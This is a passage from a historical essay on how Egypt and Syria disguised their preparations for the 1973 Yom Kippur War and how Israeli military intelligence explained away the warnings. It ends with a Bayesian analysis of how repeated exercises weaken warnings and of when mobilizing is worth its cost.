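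Egypt's front-line divisions consisted of regulars, so releasing a few reservists as a reassuring signal barely weakened the force that would cross the canal.

Edmondson quotes Major General Avraham Adan, who led an Israeli armoured division in the war, recalling how he watched from the other bank as the Egyptians practised crossings opposite Balah Island and breached barriers with jets of water. This openness reassured the Israelis, who reasoned that the fact that "they are training in our presence shows that they have no serious ...".

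The Israelis treated the training as evidence about Egypt's intentions and paid too little attention to the skill the Egyptian engineers were acquiring. Exercises made Egypt better able to attack even when no attack was planned to follow them. By the end of 1972 Israel had several years of evidence that the Egyptians were not about to cross the canal, but that evidence also showed that they were getting better at crossing it. The exercises also let the Egyptians see how Israel responded to the threat of a crossing.

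### Tahrir 41

Egypt scheduled its autumn 1973 exercise, Tahrir 41 ("Liberation 41"), for 1 to 7 October. Israel knew the exercise's guidelines and scenario in advance. According to Tovy, the Israeli army concluded that it was routine and identical to those of earlier years.

In the scenario, the Egyptian army crossed the canal, destroyed the Bar-Lev Line and reached the international border, conquering all of Sinai in seven days. Egypt plainly could not do this, and Tovy argues that the implausible goal helped convince Israel that it was watching only an exercise. The goal also matched AMAN's assumption that if Egypt went to war, it would try to take the whole peninsula.

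Edmondson's account of Egyptian planning suggests where the scenario for the Tahrir 41 exercise may have come from. Egypt openly prepared a plan to seize the Sinai passes, first called Operation 41 and then Granite II. It discussed this plan with the Soviet Union and used it to win Syria's commitment. Meanwhile, it secretly prepared a limited crossing, High Minarets, which Shazly renamed Badr. Tahrir 41 shared a number with the plan to seize the passes and had a similar goal. An observer who took the exercise as a guide to Egyptian thinking would have learned about that plan, which Egypt had decided not to carry out.

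The opening moves of both wars were the same, however, because any offensive in Sinai had to begin by getting men and tanks over the canal. The Tahrir 41 exercise could therefore hide much of the preparation.

| Preparation | What an exercise required | What the attack required | What Egypt hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Five divisions at the canal | The same five divisions | The order to advance |
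| Reservists | A call-up followed by a release | A call-up | That most of the men would still be in uniform on 6 October |
| Bridging equipment | Convoys to the canal and back | Equipment in place near the bank | The equipment that stayed behind |
| Alert | High readiness | High readiness | The reason for it |
| Objective | All of Sinai in seven days | A strip about 10 km deep | The real objective |

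The infantry needed the least disguise. Five divisions guarded the canal from defensive positions all year and stayed there until the attack, so their presence gave no warning.

The bridges were the hardest thing to hide, because the operation depended on crossing at several points at once and a single convoy of bridging equipment needed hundreds of vehicles. The Egyptians therefore moved the equipment in instalments. Starting several weeks before the exercise, convoys made repeated trips to different parts of the canal zone, left some of their equipment hidden near the water and returned west. By the day of the attack, everything the army needed for the first stage of the crossing was on the west bank.

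An Israeli analyst who counted convoys would have seen them go up and come back, as in any exercise. To tell an attack from an exercise, he would have needed to know how much each convoy was carrying when it left. The Egyptians had found a step where the two differed, and they hid only that step.

The Egyptians also kept up normal routines at the front. Until the morning of 6 October, Israeli lookouts could see Egyptian soldiers walking without helmets or weapons, swimming and fishing in the canal. The Egyptian army invited soldiers to sign up for the pilgrimage to Mecca and sent the messages over open channels so that Israel would intercept them. Training courses continued, as did civilian life and work near the canal, until the war started.

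The navy also had a cover story. The Egyptian newspaper Watani reports that warships left on 2 October to block the Bab al-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, under the pretext of going to Southeast Asia for maintenance. It says they started from the Mediterranean, which is hard to believe because the Suez Canal was closed and they would have had to sail around Africa.

### The press, oil and diplomacy

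In Tovy's account, the deception team's most important job was to supply Arab and foreign newspapers with reports of an army short of weapons and unable to maintain the ones it had. In March 1973 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* quoted Jim Hoagland, the *Washington Post*'s correspondent in Cairo. His Egyptian sources had told him that Egypt's air defences had been wide open since the previous summer, and that most of the military thought renewing the war would be suicidal.

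This description had been at least partly true. The Egyptian army was in a bad state in the months after the Soviet advisers left, and Hoagland's sources may have been candid. The army then improved considerably as the war approached, but Egypt kept the old description in circulation. Repeating it was safer than inventing a story, because Israel could check what it heard against what it already knew.

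Other leaks described severe disagreements between Egypt and Syria, which made a joint attack seem less likely. *Al-Ahram*, the Egyptian regime's official paper, argued that Arab producers should use oil to make the United States press Israel. From June 1973 Sadat's speeches became milder. He called for more diplomatic pressure through the United Nations and said Egypt should concentrate on its economy in the near term. A few weeks before the war he was publicly discussing an oil pipeline from Suez to the Mediterranean that an American company was to build.

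Sadat did not have to lie about most of this. He wanted American pressure on Israel, and Arab producers did impose an oil embargo during the war. Israelis wrongly treated oil and diplomacy as alternatives to fighting, when Sadat meant to use all three.

The diplomatic signals are harder to classify. Mansour treats the travels of Egyptian ministers as camouflage. As war approached, the foreign minister was in the United States, the finance minister went to Britain and the transport minister went to Spain. The war minister's wife was supposedly about to have urgent surgery in London. On 27 September, Mansour writes, Cairo instructed its missions at the UN and elsewhere to take a "peaceful" tone. In early October the foreign ministry announced that Princess Margaret, the British queen's sister, would visit Cairo on 7 October. Mansour says the attack came a day after her visit, but by his own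 dates it came a day before.

Tovy's simpler explanation for the ministers' absence is that nobody had told them about the war. Sadat kept the foreign minister, Mohamed Hassan al-Zayyat, out of the small circle that knew about the deception. Both explanations may be correct, since a foreign minister who sincerely wants a settlement is more convincing than one who is pretending. Tovy doubts, though, that historians can yet say whether Sadat's contacts with Washington were a deception. Sadat may have kept them up as a real alternative in case he lost his nerve or Israel saw through the plan.

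That doubt should apply to much of Mansour's list. He describes a single plan that included every trip and speech. The evidence also fits a smaller plan that covered the exercise, the bridges and the press, with the president making use of other events as they arose. Israel would have seen the same signals whether the plan was large or small.

### What Egyptian officers knew

Egypt's best protection was that most of the people Israel could watch, overhear or question believed the preparations were only an exercise. Tovy, relying on Shazly's memoir, writes that division commanders learned on 3 October when the attack would take place, and brigade and battalion commanders learned on 5 October.

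According to a popular statistic, 93 per cent of Egyptian officers did not know about the attack two days beforehand. The underlying numbers come from Major General Shmuel Gonen, who commanded Israel's southern front and mentioned them to the Agranat Commission almost as an aside. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* (2014) reports his testimony from the declassified record. Of the 281 Egyptian officers Israel had captured and interrogated, 18 had known by 4 October that Egypt was planning to attack, and another seven knew by 5 October. So 93.6 per cent did not know on 4 October, and 91 per cent still did not know the day before the war.

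These percentages describe prisoners, not the Egyptian officer corps as a whole. Captured officers come mostly from fighting units, so the sample probably includes few of the headquarters staff who planned the war. Prisoners may also have had reasons to hide what they knew.

The numbers don't quite fit Shazly's timetable either. If only division commanders knew on 3 October and brigade commanders were not told until 5 October, hardly any of the captured officers should have known by 4 October, yet eighteen did. Perhaps some commanders told their staffs early, or some officers worked it out from what they were doing. Still, an agent who asked a typical Egyptian officer about Tahrir 41 in the first days of October would have received an honest but wrong answer.

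### Syria

Historians know much less about Syria's part. Tovy notes that Syrian leaders, unlike the Egyptians, have not published memoirs, and that Syrian archives are closed to researchers. He has no doubt that Syria's deception was less sophisticated than Egypt's, and according to HistoryNet, the Syrians did little to conceal their military preparations.

The Syrians had less to conceal than the Egyptians. No canal separated the armies on the Golan, and Syrian regulars stayed on alert all year, between a few hundred metres and several kilometres from the Israelis. The army could therefore switch from defence to attack very quickly, with almost no visible preparation.

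Israel was also used to fighting on the Syrian front. After the attack on Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics in September 1972, the Israeli army struck terrorist bases in Syria, and its exchanges of fire with the Syrian army on the Golan continued into 1973. None of this fighting became a general war. Israelis had become used to preparations on the canal that were not followed by an attack and to shooting on the Golan that stopped, and they expected any Syrian operation to last less than a day.

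On 13 September 1973 the Israeli air force shot down twelve Syrian MiGs and lost one aircraft. Tension between the two armies was then at its height, and Syria had two obvious reasons to strengthen its front. It might have feared another Israeli blow, or it might have wanted limited revenge. AMAN accordingly interpreted the Syrian moves as a defensive precaution or as preparation for a small operation in the northern Golan. Syria is unlikely to have sought the air battle as a cover, given that it lost twelve aircraft, but the battle gave its build-up an innocent explanation.

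The defensive interpretation was reasonable, because Syria had good reason to fear an Israeli first strike, and massing troops to meet one looks much like preparing to attack. In the consultation of December 1972, Elazar had said that if a joint Arab attack was impending, Israel should strike Syria first, hard enough to keep it out of any war for at least several years. The Syrians also guarded their real purpose even more closely than the Egyptians did, and told their commanders only on the morning of 6 October that they would go to war that day.

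Israel's Northern Command remained worried, and the army sent another armoured brigade to the Golan Heights. But AMAN's forecast there still depended on its interpretation of Tahrir 41, the Egyptian exercise. On 30 September the general staff concluded that Egypt was only holding an exercise and did not intend to go to war. It therefore judged that Syria was also unlikely to start an all-out war, although Syria might attempt a raid or a one-day battle.

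## How the warnings of the last two weeks were explained away

On 24 September 1973 Major General Yitzhak Hofi, who commanded Israel's northern front, told the general staff that he might get too little notice of a Syrian attack. Syria had moved more forces to the Golan and covered them with anti-aircraft missiles. The Agranat Commission noted his concern in its partial report, which the *Journal of Palestine Studies* printed as *Israel* (1974). The next evening King Hussein of Jordan brought Israel a much broader warning.

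### Hussein's warning

Jordan was officially at war with Israel, but Hussein had been meeting Israeli leaders secretly for years. On 25 September he flew to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see Meir. Brookings' *Enigma* reconstructs the conversation from Israeli and Jordanian accounts published since Hussein's death. Two weeks earlier, Sadat and Assad had asked him in Cairo whether Jordan would join an attack on Israel, and he had told them to leave him alone. He also had a report from "a very, very sensitive source in Syria" that the Syrian army was ready for war and in position to attack. Meir asked whether Egypt would fight too, and Hussein answered, "I think they will cooperate."

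Hussein gave no date and probably did not know one. The first Israeli newspaper accounts, in 1993, credited him with explicitly warning of the attack, but he maintained that he learned of the war only when it started. Brookings' version falls between the two, which makes it more believable. Hussein's source was a Syrian division commander whom Jordanian intelligence had recruited.

Meir telephoned Dayan at about midnight, and Dayan promised to reinforce the Golan. The next day he discussed the warning with Zeira and Shalev, who dismissed it as vague and probably guesswork. That was a fair description of what Hussein had inferred from the talks in Cairo, but it was no reason to discount a Syrian general's report about his own army. Zeira repeated that the chance of war was very low.

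Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who ran AMAN's Jordan desk, had listened to the meeting through earphones from a back room. He told Shalev that the "bottom line" was war with both Egypt and Syria. Shalev called him an alarmist. Yet Keniezer's conclusion followed from AMAN's own belief that Syria would not fight without Egypt. If that belief was right and Syria was ready to fight, Egypt probably was too. AMAN reasoned only that Syria would not fight because Egypt would not, so no evidence about the Syrian army could raise its estimate of the chance of war on either front.

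Dayan visited the Golan on 26 September, sent some tanks and artillery there and publicly warned the Syrians, although he too thought war unlikely. Meir left for Strasbourg and then Vienna, and did not return until 2 October.

On 30 September the CIA gave Israel a fuller version of Hussein's information. According to this report, three Syrian infantry divisions and two armoured divisions were ready to attack at twilight on an unspecified day. The Israelis told the CIA not to worry. The report came from the same Syrian general as Hussein's information, so it added detail but was not independent confirmation. The Jerusalem Post's *Yom Kippur War*, an opinion article of September 2026, counts eleven foreign intelligence warnings in September 1973, and some of the others may also have shared a source.

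### Dissent in the first days of October

Egypt's exercise, Tahrir 41, began on 1 October. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer at Southern Command, wrote that day that the exercise might be a cover for war. In a second paper on 3 October, he listed features of the Egyptian deployment that did not fit an exercise. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, did not forward the papers because he accepted AMAN's official view, which had already reached Southern Command, that Egypt was holding an exercise. AMAN's leaders learned of the papers only after the war, so they never had to explain Siman-Tov's evidence away.

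Colonel Aviezer Yaari, the head of AMAN's Syrian section, went around his superiors and warned Northern Command that war was likely in October. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports from Yaari's testimony that Shalev reprimanded him for it. When Yaari asked what he should have told Northern Command, the answer was that "nothing is happening". He left the warning out of his daily report of 3 October, and told the Agranat Commission that he blamed himself "for not screaming to the heavens". Ynet's *Aviezer Yaari, IDF general rebuked over Yom Kippur War warning, dies* dates his warning to 1 October and adds that he also gave it to Major General Albert Mendler, who commanded the armoured division in Sinai.

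Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who headed AMAN's signals intelligence, noticed Egyptian activity around the Gulf of Suez, outside the area of the exercise. According to Cohen (2014), in *Israel had enough info to prepare for 1973 Yom Kippur war*, he told Zeira that he accepted the research branch's view but that it might be a mistake, and he asked for 100 to 150 reservists to help him check. Zeira replied that intelligence had to protect the country's nerves, and that he would not permit "even a quarter of a reservist".

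Zeira's argument was a reasonable one against calling up 200,000 men, but it hardly applied to calling up 150, who could have tested the estimate without disturbing the economy or alarming Egypt. According to Brookings, on 1 October he also refused to bring in more analysts.

AMAN had ample information about Syria. On 2 October it distributed a top-secret review of the Syrian plan to capture the Golan, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. The review opened with information that a major Syrian attack was expected from the end of September. It described the preparations in detail, then judged that the Syrians did not think they could succeed alone, mainly because they were weak in the air. That judgment was probably correct, but Syria planned to attack together with Egypt.

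The next day Meir met her security advisers. Zeira was ill, so Shalev gave the briefing. Nobody had invited Zamir. Air photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the Golan, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May. The missiles were easy to explain as a precaution, because Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft three weeks before, but the tanks were harder to explain that way. Shalev still attributed the build-up to fear of Israel, and reminded Meir that AMAN had been right in May.

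Shalev ended by saying that a joint war did not seem likely to him, "since there has been no change in their assessment of the state of forces". Counting tanks could not disprove this reason, because it concerned what Egyptian leaders thought of the military balance. Nobody present disagreed. Meir thanked him for calming her and put the subject on the agenda of the regular cabinet meeting on Sunday, 7 October.

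### What the Israelis could see at the canal

The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment* reports that by 5 October, lookouts had been watching large convoys enter the Egyptian lines for a week. The Egyptians were raising their sand ramparts daily to get better firing positions, and they were preparing dozens of places to launch rubber boats. Mendler, who was due to hand over his division that Sunday, turned his farewell party into a war briefing.

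The Agranat Commission later described the deployment on the two fronts as unprecedented in both the size of the forces and the way they faced the lines. The five infantry divisions at the canal were a familiar sight, but Marwan reported that two more divisions had moved up from the Cairo area during the week, so that nearly all of Egypt's army was at the front. When the war began, the first Egyptian wave had 1,300 tanks and 2,000 guns by Brookings' count, while a single Israeli armoured division with 290 tanks stood behind the canal forts.

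The Tahrir 41 exercise could account for a lot of this. But the more realistic the Egyptians made their preparations, the more readily they could attack from them, even if they were rehearsing. According to the transcript reported in Gross's *'Odds of war lower than low'*, generals at the general staff meeting on 5 October noted that Egypt and Syria were "capable of attacking in a very short amount of time". They no longer disputed this capability, and relied on AMAN's judgment that neither country intended to attack.

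### The Soviet evacuation

On the night of 4 October, reports reached Israel that the Soviet Union was sending transport planes to Cairo and Damascus to evacuate its advisers' families. Sadat and Assad had told the Soviet ambassadors that war was imminent. The evacuation was the indicator that the Egyptian exercise, Tahrir 41, could not explain, because an exercise would not have endangered the families or given Moscow a reason to evacuate them from Damascus.

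The evacuation also ended AMAN's habit of explaining the two fronts separately. Until then, AMAN had said that Egypt was holding an exercise and Syria was afraid of Israel, and both could be true. But Soviet families were leaving both countries at once, which suggested a common cause. Moscow might have expected an Arab attack or an Israeli one, or it might have quarrelled with both governments, as it had with Sadat in 1972. AMAN now relied more on fear as an explanation. Hanan Shai, in JNS's *Golda Meir*, quotes its statement on 5 October that the Egyptians too were "truly apprehensive".

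Zeira told a meeting in Dayan's office that "the Soviet thing is the most problematic and serious", according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. He still concluded that he did not see Egypt and Syria attacking.

Zeira's two remarks are less inconsistent than they sound. In its long review that day, AMAN conceded that the emergency deployment on the canal looked like preparation for an offensive. It still rated the probability of an attack low because, to the best of its knowledge, Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces. The evacuation showed what Moscow expected but was not direct evidence of how Sadat rated his army, so Zeira could be troubled by it and still keep the estimate. He needed to ask whether a belief AMAN had formed years earlier about Sadat's calculations deserved more trust than the behaviour of a government that was talking to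 Sadat that week.

At 16:45 on 5 October AMAN received a message explaining why the Soviets were leaving. According to The Jerusalem Post, it said the Syrians had told them to leave because Egypt and Syria intended to go to war with Israel. Brookings describes what is probably the same message as an intercepted call by Iraq's ambassador in Moscow. AMAN's staff prepared an urgent report, but Meir and Elazar did not see it until 06:35 the next morning, almost fourteen hours later. Shalev told the commission in writing that Zeira had ordered the delay. Zeira did not remember doing so. He wrote that AMAN had not thought the news added to its assessment, and may have hoped for something more significant soon.

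Ben-Porat testified about a very similar message, which used the word "war" and connected it with the departure of the Soviet advisers. He had translated it himself and thought the army could have mobilized within the hour. Cohen dates the message to 3 October, which is hard to reconcile with an airlift that began a day later. If the date is right, AMAN had the explanation for the airlift before the airlift began.

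The table sets out how AMAN dealt with the main indicators.

| Indicator | Who reported it | AMAN's reading | What the reading assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September: Syria ready for war, Egypt likely to join | King Hussein | Vague, probably guesswork | Hussein's Syrian source was no better informed than he was |
| By 3 October: 850 tanks and 31 missile batteries near the Golan | Air reconnaissance | Fear of an Israeli strike | Syria had more than tripled its forward tanks only to defend itself |
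| 1 and 3 October: features of the Egyptian deployment that did not fit an exercise | Siman-Tov | None, because his papers stopped at Southern Command | Gedaliah assumed that AMAN's official view was right |
| 1 to 5 October: unprecedented Egyptian forces, boat ramps, activity outside the exercise area | Lookouts, air reconnaissance, signals intelligence | Tahrir 41 | Egypt would rehearse on this scale and then go home |
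| 4 and 5 October: Soviet families leave both countries | Overnight reports | Serious, with no firm explanation | Moscow feared an Israeli attack, or had fallen out with both allies together |
| 5 October, 16:45: Syria says that it and Egypt intend war | Probably an intercepted call | Nothing new | A clearer report would arrive in time |
| Night of 5 October: attack on both fronts the next day | Marwan, through Zamir | War at 18:00 | Egypt had not changed the hour in its plan |

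Most of these assumptions were tolerable on their own. AMAN needed nearly all of them to be true at once.

*From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (Israel State Archives, 2014) records that Israel sent its evaluation to Washington on the evening of 5 October. Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's assistant, replied that American intelligence also thought the Arab deployments were defensive, though he could not understand the Soviet flights. This was not an independent second opinion, because the Americans had relied on Israel's judgment in forming their own, an attitude Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later summed up as "the Israelis know best". Their reply therefore partly repeated AMAN's own estimate.

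### The special means

Israel had one more source that could have tested the estimate. AMAN called it the "special means" of collection. Its exact nature is still secret, but the usual account is that Israeli commandos had attached listening devices to Egyptian military telephone lines, and operators in Israel could switch them on remotely. The Egyptians knew Israel could intercept their radio, so AMAN expected them to use the telephone for anything sensitive.

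During the alarm of May 1973, the devices helped show that an Egyptian exercise was only an exercise. Israel's leaders came to expect at least 48 hours' warning from them. That summer the Egyptians apparently found some other Israeli equipment, and from June AMAN ran the devices only for brief maintenance tests. Only Zeira could order them switched on.

From 1 October, Zeira's subordinates urged him to activate the devices Israel had planted in Egypt to detect an attack. Colonel Menahem Digli, AMAN's head of collection, testified that he asked two or three times a day, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*. Zeira feared that the Egyptians would discover the devices. The risk was real, because Israel could replace them only by sending men into Egypt again. But the devices were of little use if AMAN would not activate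 them when it suspected an attack. Zeira authorized a test on the night of 4 October but did not order full operation until the morning the war began.

Zeira had told the commission that he would risk using the devices when he lacked an explanation for what he saw. Haaretz's *Israel's Leaders Misled on 'Special Intel Means' Ahead of the 1973 War* quotes his account of that week from a chapter of the commission's report that stayed secret for nearly fifty years. He said he had plenty of information but "lacked an explanation for it", so he thought about how to interpret what he had rather than how to look for what was missing. By his own account, then, the situation met his condition for using the devices.

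Zeira's superiors believed that the devices were already on. Meir testified that this was entirely clear to her. Israel Galili, a minister close to her, was "completely certain" of it and told the commission that he was shocked to learn otherwise. On 5 October Dayan asked Zeira whether anything was unusual on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet." Elazar asked twice during the week whether AMAN was using all its sources, and understood that it was. He later told Ben-Porat he had reasoned that if no sign of war was coming from the devices, "that means that everything is okay".

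Elazar's inference would have been reasonable if someone had been listening. Suppose, with invented figures, that he put the chance of war at 20 per cent, and thought that the devices would pick up nine attacks in ten and never raise a false alarm. Silence would then leave a chance of

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.024

or about 2 per cent. With the devices off, silence is certain whether war is coming or not, and the chance stays at 20 per cent. Israel's leaders were making the large downward correction when they were entitled to none. The better they thought the devices were, the more the silence misled them.

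Zeira disputes that the devices were off at the crucial time. He told Israel Hayom that he had a document from their operator showing that they ran from Thursday night until 11:00 on Friday, 5 October, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis also rejects the description of this operation as a technical check. Yossi Langotsky, whose unit was responsible for the devices, insists that it was a technical check and that he had orders to report by 6:00 on Friday. Even by Zeira's account, nobody was listening to the devices for most of the week in which his superiors were reassured by the lack of warning from them.

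It is less certain that the devices would have given a warning. Kipnis says that the Egyptians used paper envelopes, delivered by hand, to send the order to switch from exercise to attack. Noam Shapira, a signals intelligence officer on the Egyptian front, doubts that the devices would have added anything. The commission declined to guess. If Kipnis and Shapira are right, even a working device would have picked up no warning, and Elazar should have given the silence much less weight than he did.

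### "Low" and "lower than low"

Between 25 September and 5 October, the evidence for war grew nearly every day, but AMAN's stated probability of war hardly changed. Zeira called it very low after Hussein's visit, and Shalev called war unlikely on 3 October. On 5 October, AMAN's review still put the probability at "low", and Zeira told the general staff that the odds of a coordinated attack were "lower than low".

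These words hid a change in what people thought. The Agranat Commission found that AMAN's confidence began to weaken on the morning of 5 October. The Israel State Archives goes further, reporting that Dayan, Elazar and Zeira himself had begun to think war was possible, perhaps even on Yom Kippur. Within AMAN's research branch, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria already thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the estimate did not know this.

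AMAN called the probability of war "low" without giving a number, so the word could cover both a 1% and a 20% chance. An officer whose private estimate had risen from 1% to 20% could honestly go on using it. But because Israel needed 24 hours to call up its army, that rise would have been enough to justify mobilizing instead of waiting.

### The last day

On 5 October the regular army was on its highest alert, but Elazar still did not call up the reserves. He expected a clearer warning if war was coming. The commission held that he should have recommended a partial mobilization at the beginning of the week, to match the forces across the lines, and a large one by the morning of 5 October, even without knowing what the enemy intended.

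That evening in London, Marwan told Zamir there was a 99 per cent chance of an attack the next day, leaving 1 per cent in case Sadat changed his mind. According to Ynet, Zamir's telegram also records that Sadat had decided on war by 25 September and had told nobody the date. Marwan seems to have worked out the date himself. In Brookings' account, he had heard that Egypt's national airline was moving its aircraft to Libya on 5 October, and he knew from the war plans that an attack would follow within 24 hours.

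Marwan took the hour from the same plans, which had the attack starting at 18:00. But the Egyptian editor Mohamed Heikal wrote that on 3 October Egypt's war minister and the Syrians had agreed on 14:00, a compromise between Egypt, which wanted to attack at dusk, and Syria, which wanted to start earlier. Marwan apparently did not know this. The most valuable warning of the war was therefore partly inferred from an out-of-date plan, and Israel's commanders considered its hour as certain as its date.

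Meir's military secretary woke her with Zamir's message at 03:50 on 6 October. Dayan heard the news shortly before 06:00 and told the army not to order a general mobilization on that basis. He and Elazar then argued in Meir's office over the size of the call-up. She approved the mobilization of a defensive force at 09:05 and full mobilization at 09:25, almost five hours after AMAN told the army that war was coming that day and just over four and a half hours before it began.

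Elazar also proposed striking first, to destroy the Syrian air force and hit the missile batteries. Meir refused, because she expected to need American support and Kissinger had advised Israel never to appear to have started a war. Zamir passed on Marwan's suggestion that Israel publish the plan, since Egypt might call off the attack once it knew that surprise was lost. Instead of publishing it, Meir told the American ambassador that Israel knew of the plans, and asked Washington to intervene with Egypt and the Soviet Union.

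The cabinet met at noon, and several ministers first learned then that war was expected. Meir said it might start at 16:00, but that the hour was uncertain. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that she was still speaking when the siren went off. "So they did surprise us, after all," she said.

A full call-up ordered at 10:00 on 5 October would have given Elazar 28 hours before the attack, four more than he said he needed. If the message of 16:45 had reached him at once and persuaded Meir to mobilize, he would have had a little over 21 hours. But a single report that contradicted AMAN's estimate might not have persuaded her. Instead, the reservists mobilized in haste, outside the normal timetables, with the fighting already under way. The four-hour error did further damage at the canal, where not all the regular tanks were in position when the Egyptians opened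 fire.

By the next morning the Egyptians had surrounded many of the canal forts, and the main Syrian force had broken through on the Golan. Brookings estimates that Israel lost 300 of its 500 tanks on the two fronts in the first days. Earlier mobilization would not have prevented all of this, because the Arab armies had anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles that Israel had underestimated. But Riedel, in *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy*, judges that even the few hours of warning from Marwan probably saved Israel from losing the Golan.

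## The arithmetic of repeated exercises

An analyst who has often watched an army mass on the border and go home again has good reason to be less alarmed the next time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much less alarmed the analyst should be. It also explains how Egypt's exercises could have misled even an analyst who reasoned correctly.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

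The rule is simplest with odds. If the probability of war is 1 per cent, the odds are 1 to 99, or one chance of war against 99 chances of peace. New evidence changes them as follows:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if war is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if war is not coming. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds of war, however alarming it looks.

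In an illustrative case with invented numbers, the chance of an Egyptian attack in a given fortnight is 1 per cent. Egypt cannot attack without deploying at the canal first, so a deployment is certain if war is coming. In peacetime Egypt deploys in 5 per cent of fortnights, slightly more than once a year. The likelihood ratio of a deployment is then 1 / 0.05, or 20. A deployment therefore raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17 per cent.

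Now suppose that Egypt holds exercises so often that it deploys in 50 per cent of peaceful fortnights. The ratio falls to 1 / 0.5, or 2. After a deployment, the odds of war are 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 per cent.

Once exercises become frequent, the analyst is right to lower his estimate of the chance of war when he sees a deployment, even though Egypt is as likely to attack as before and the troops at the canal are the same. Suppose that war comes in 100 of 10,000 fortnights, always with a deployment. When exercises are rare, 495 of the 9,900 peaceful fortnights also contain a deployment, so 100 of 595 deployments lead to war, or about 17%. When exercises are frequent, 4,950 of the peaceful fortnights contain one, so 100 of 5,050 deployments lead to war, or about 2%.

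Some intelligence officers knew this arithmetic before the war. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which Zlotnick published in the CIA's journal in 1972, uses almost the same example. A foreign army moves troops to a border, and the analyst judges the move twice as likely if war is coming than if it is not, so the odds of war double.

Zlotnick also noticed a problem that suggests a ratio of 2 is too high. "No war" covers several situations, and once an analyst has settled on one of them, troop movements may be about as likely in peace as in war. In his example, a great power has threatened a small neighbour so fiercely that the analyst already expects it to apply every pressure short of invasion. The analyst would therefore expect troops on the border even without an invasion, so their ratio is close to 1. The Tahrir 41 exercise put AMAN in a similar position. Israel knew of the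 exercise in advance, so it expected Egyptian troops at the canal whether or not war was coming, and the deployment alone should hardly have changed anyone's estimate that week.

Repeated exercises had made a deployment less useful as a warning, but an analyst could still have considered the size of this one. *The Yom Kippur War*, by Segal, Ahn and Jalota, cites an American report of 5 October that Egypt's exercise and alert activities were on a much larger scale than any before. If Egypt had deployed on that scale in 5 per cent of peaceful fortnights instead of 50, the ratio would have been 20 again.

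### When to mobilize

A probability does not settle what to do, because that also depends on the costs. A government should call up its reserves when

probability of attack > cost of a false alarm / loss averted

The loss averted is the damage that mobilizing in time would prevent. If a needless call-up costs one-twentieth as much as that loss, the threshold is 5 per cent. The government should therefore mobilize in the first case above, where a deployment raises the probability to 17 per cent. It should not mobilize in the second, where the probability rises only to 2 per cent.

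In the second case, a government loses less by not mobilizing. If it mobilized at every deployment, it would order about fifty call-ups for each attack. Each call-up would lose a twentieth of what mobilizing before an attack saves, so the fifty together would lose two and a half times what they saved. A government can therefore follow the rule correctly and still be surprised.

Egypt could have achieved this by exercising much less than half the time. With the other numbers unchanged, a deployment stops justifying mobilization once deployments occur in more than about 19 per cent of peaceful fortnights, or about five a year. Egypt held its canal-crossing exercises less often than that, but in 1973 it called up reservists much more often.

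*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes American officers who argued for more than 90 minutes over what would count as an "unambiguous" warning of war and ended further apart than they began. Copple wants military plans to rely on ambiguous warning instead. The threshold supports this, because a government that waits for certainty behaves as if a false alarm did as much harm as being caught unprepared, which was plainly untrue for Israel.

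The threshold also depends on the measure. Raising the alert of the regular army costs much less than calling up 200,000 men, so it can make sense at a much lower probability of war. If a precaution costs a thousandth of the loss it averts, a government should take it once the probability of that loss reaches 0.1 per cent. Elazar's alert of 5 October and Ben-Porat's request for up to 150 reservists both fit this reasoning.

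### Evidence that an exercise does not produce

Suppose the analyst then sees something that exercises do not cause, such as the Soviet Union flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, and that this is fifty times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. The odds of war, which were 2 to 99 after the deployment, rise to 100 to 99, or a probability of about 50 per cent. This one indicator takes the estimate far above the threshold, however often Egypt has exercised.

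A second analyst sees the same evidence but starts from a 0.01 per cent probability of war, because his theory implies that war is almost impossible.

| | Analyst who starts at 1 per cent | Analyst who starts at 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| After the deployment (ratio 2) | 2 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| After the evacuation (ratio 50) | 50 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Mobilize at a threshold of 5 per cent? | Yes | No |

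The second analyst can truthfully say that he has taken the evidence into account, because he now thinks war is about a hundred times as likely as he did before. But he began so nearly certain that there would be no war that he still advises against mobilizing.

His mistake is in the starting figure. A chance of 0.01 per cent a fortnight means war about once in 385 years. Egypt and Israel had fought four wars in some 650 fortnights (1948, 1956, 1967 and 1969–70), a rate of about 0.6 per cent a fortnight. That rate is only a rough guide, since Israel struck first in two of the wars, but it is far closer to the first analyst's figure.

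The second analyst could reply that his theory overrides the historical record. Then he has to ask how sure he is of the theory. Suppose that he is 95 per cent sure, and that if he is wrong the chance of war is 5 per cent a fortnight. His overall starting figure is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0026

or about 0.26 per cent, twenty-six times what the theory alone gives. The deployment and the evacuation together raise it to about 21 per cent, and he should mobilize. AMAN did not have to abandon the Concept to take the warnings seriously. One chance in twenty that it was wrong would have been enough.

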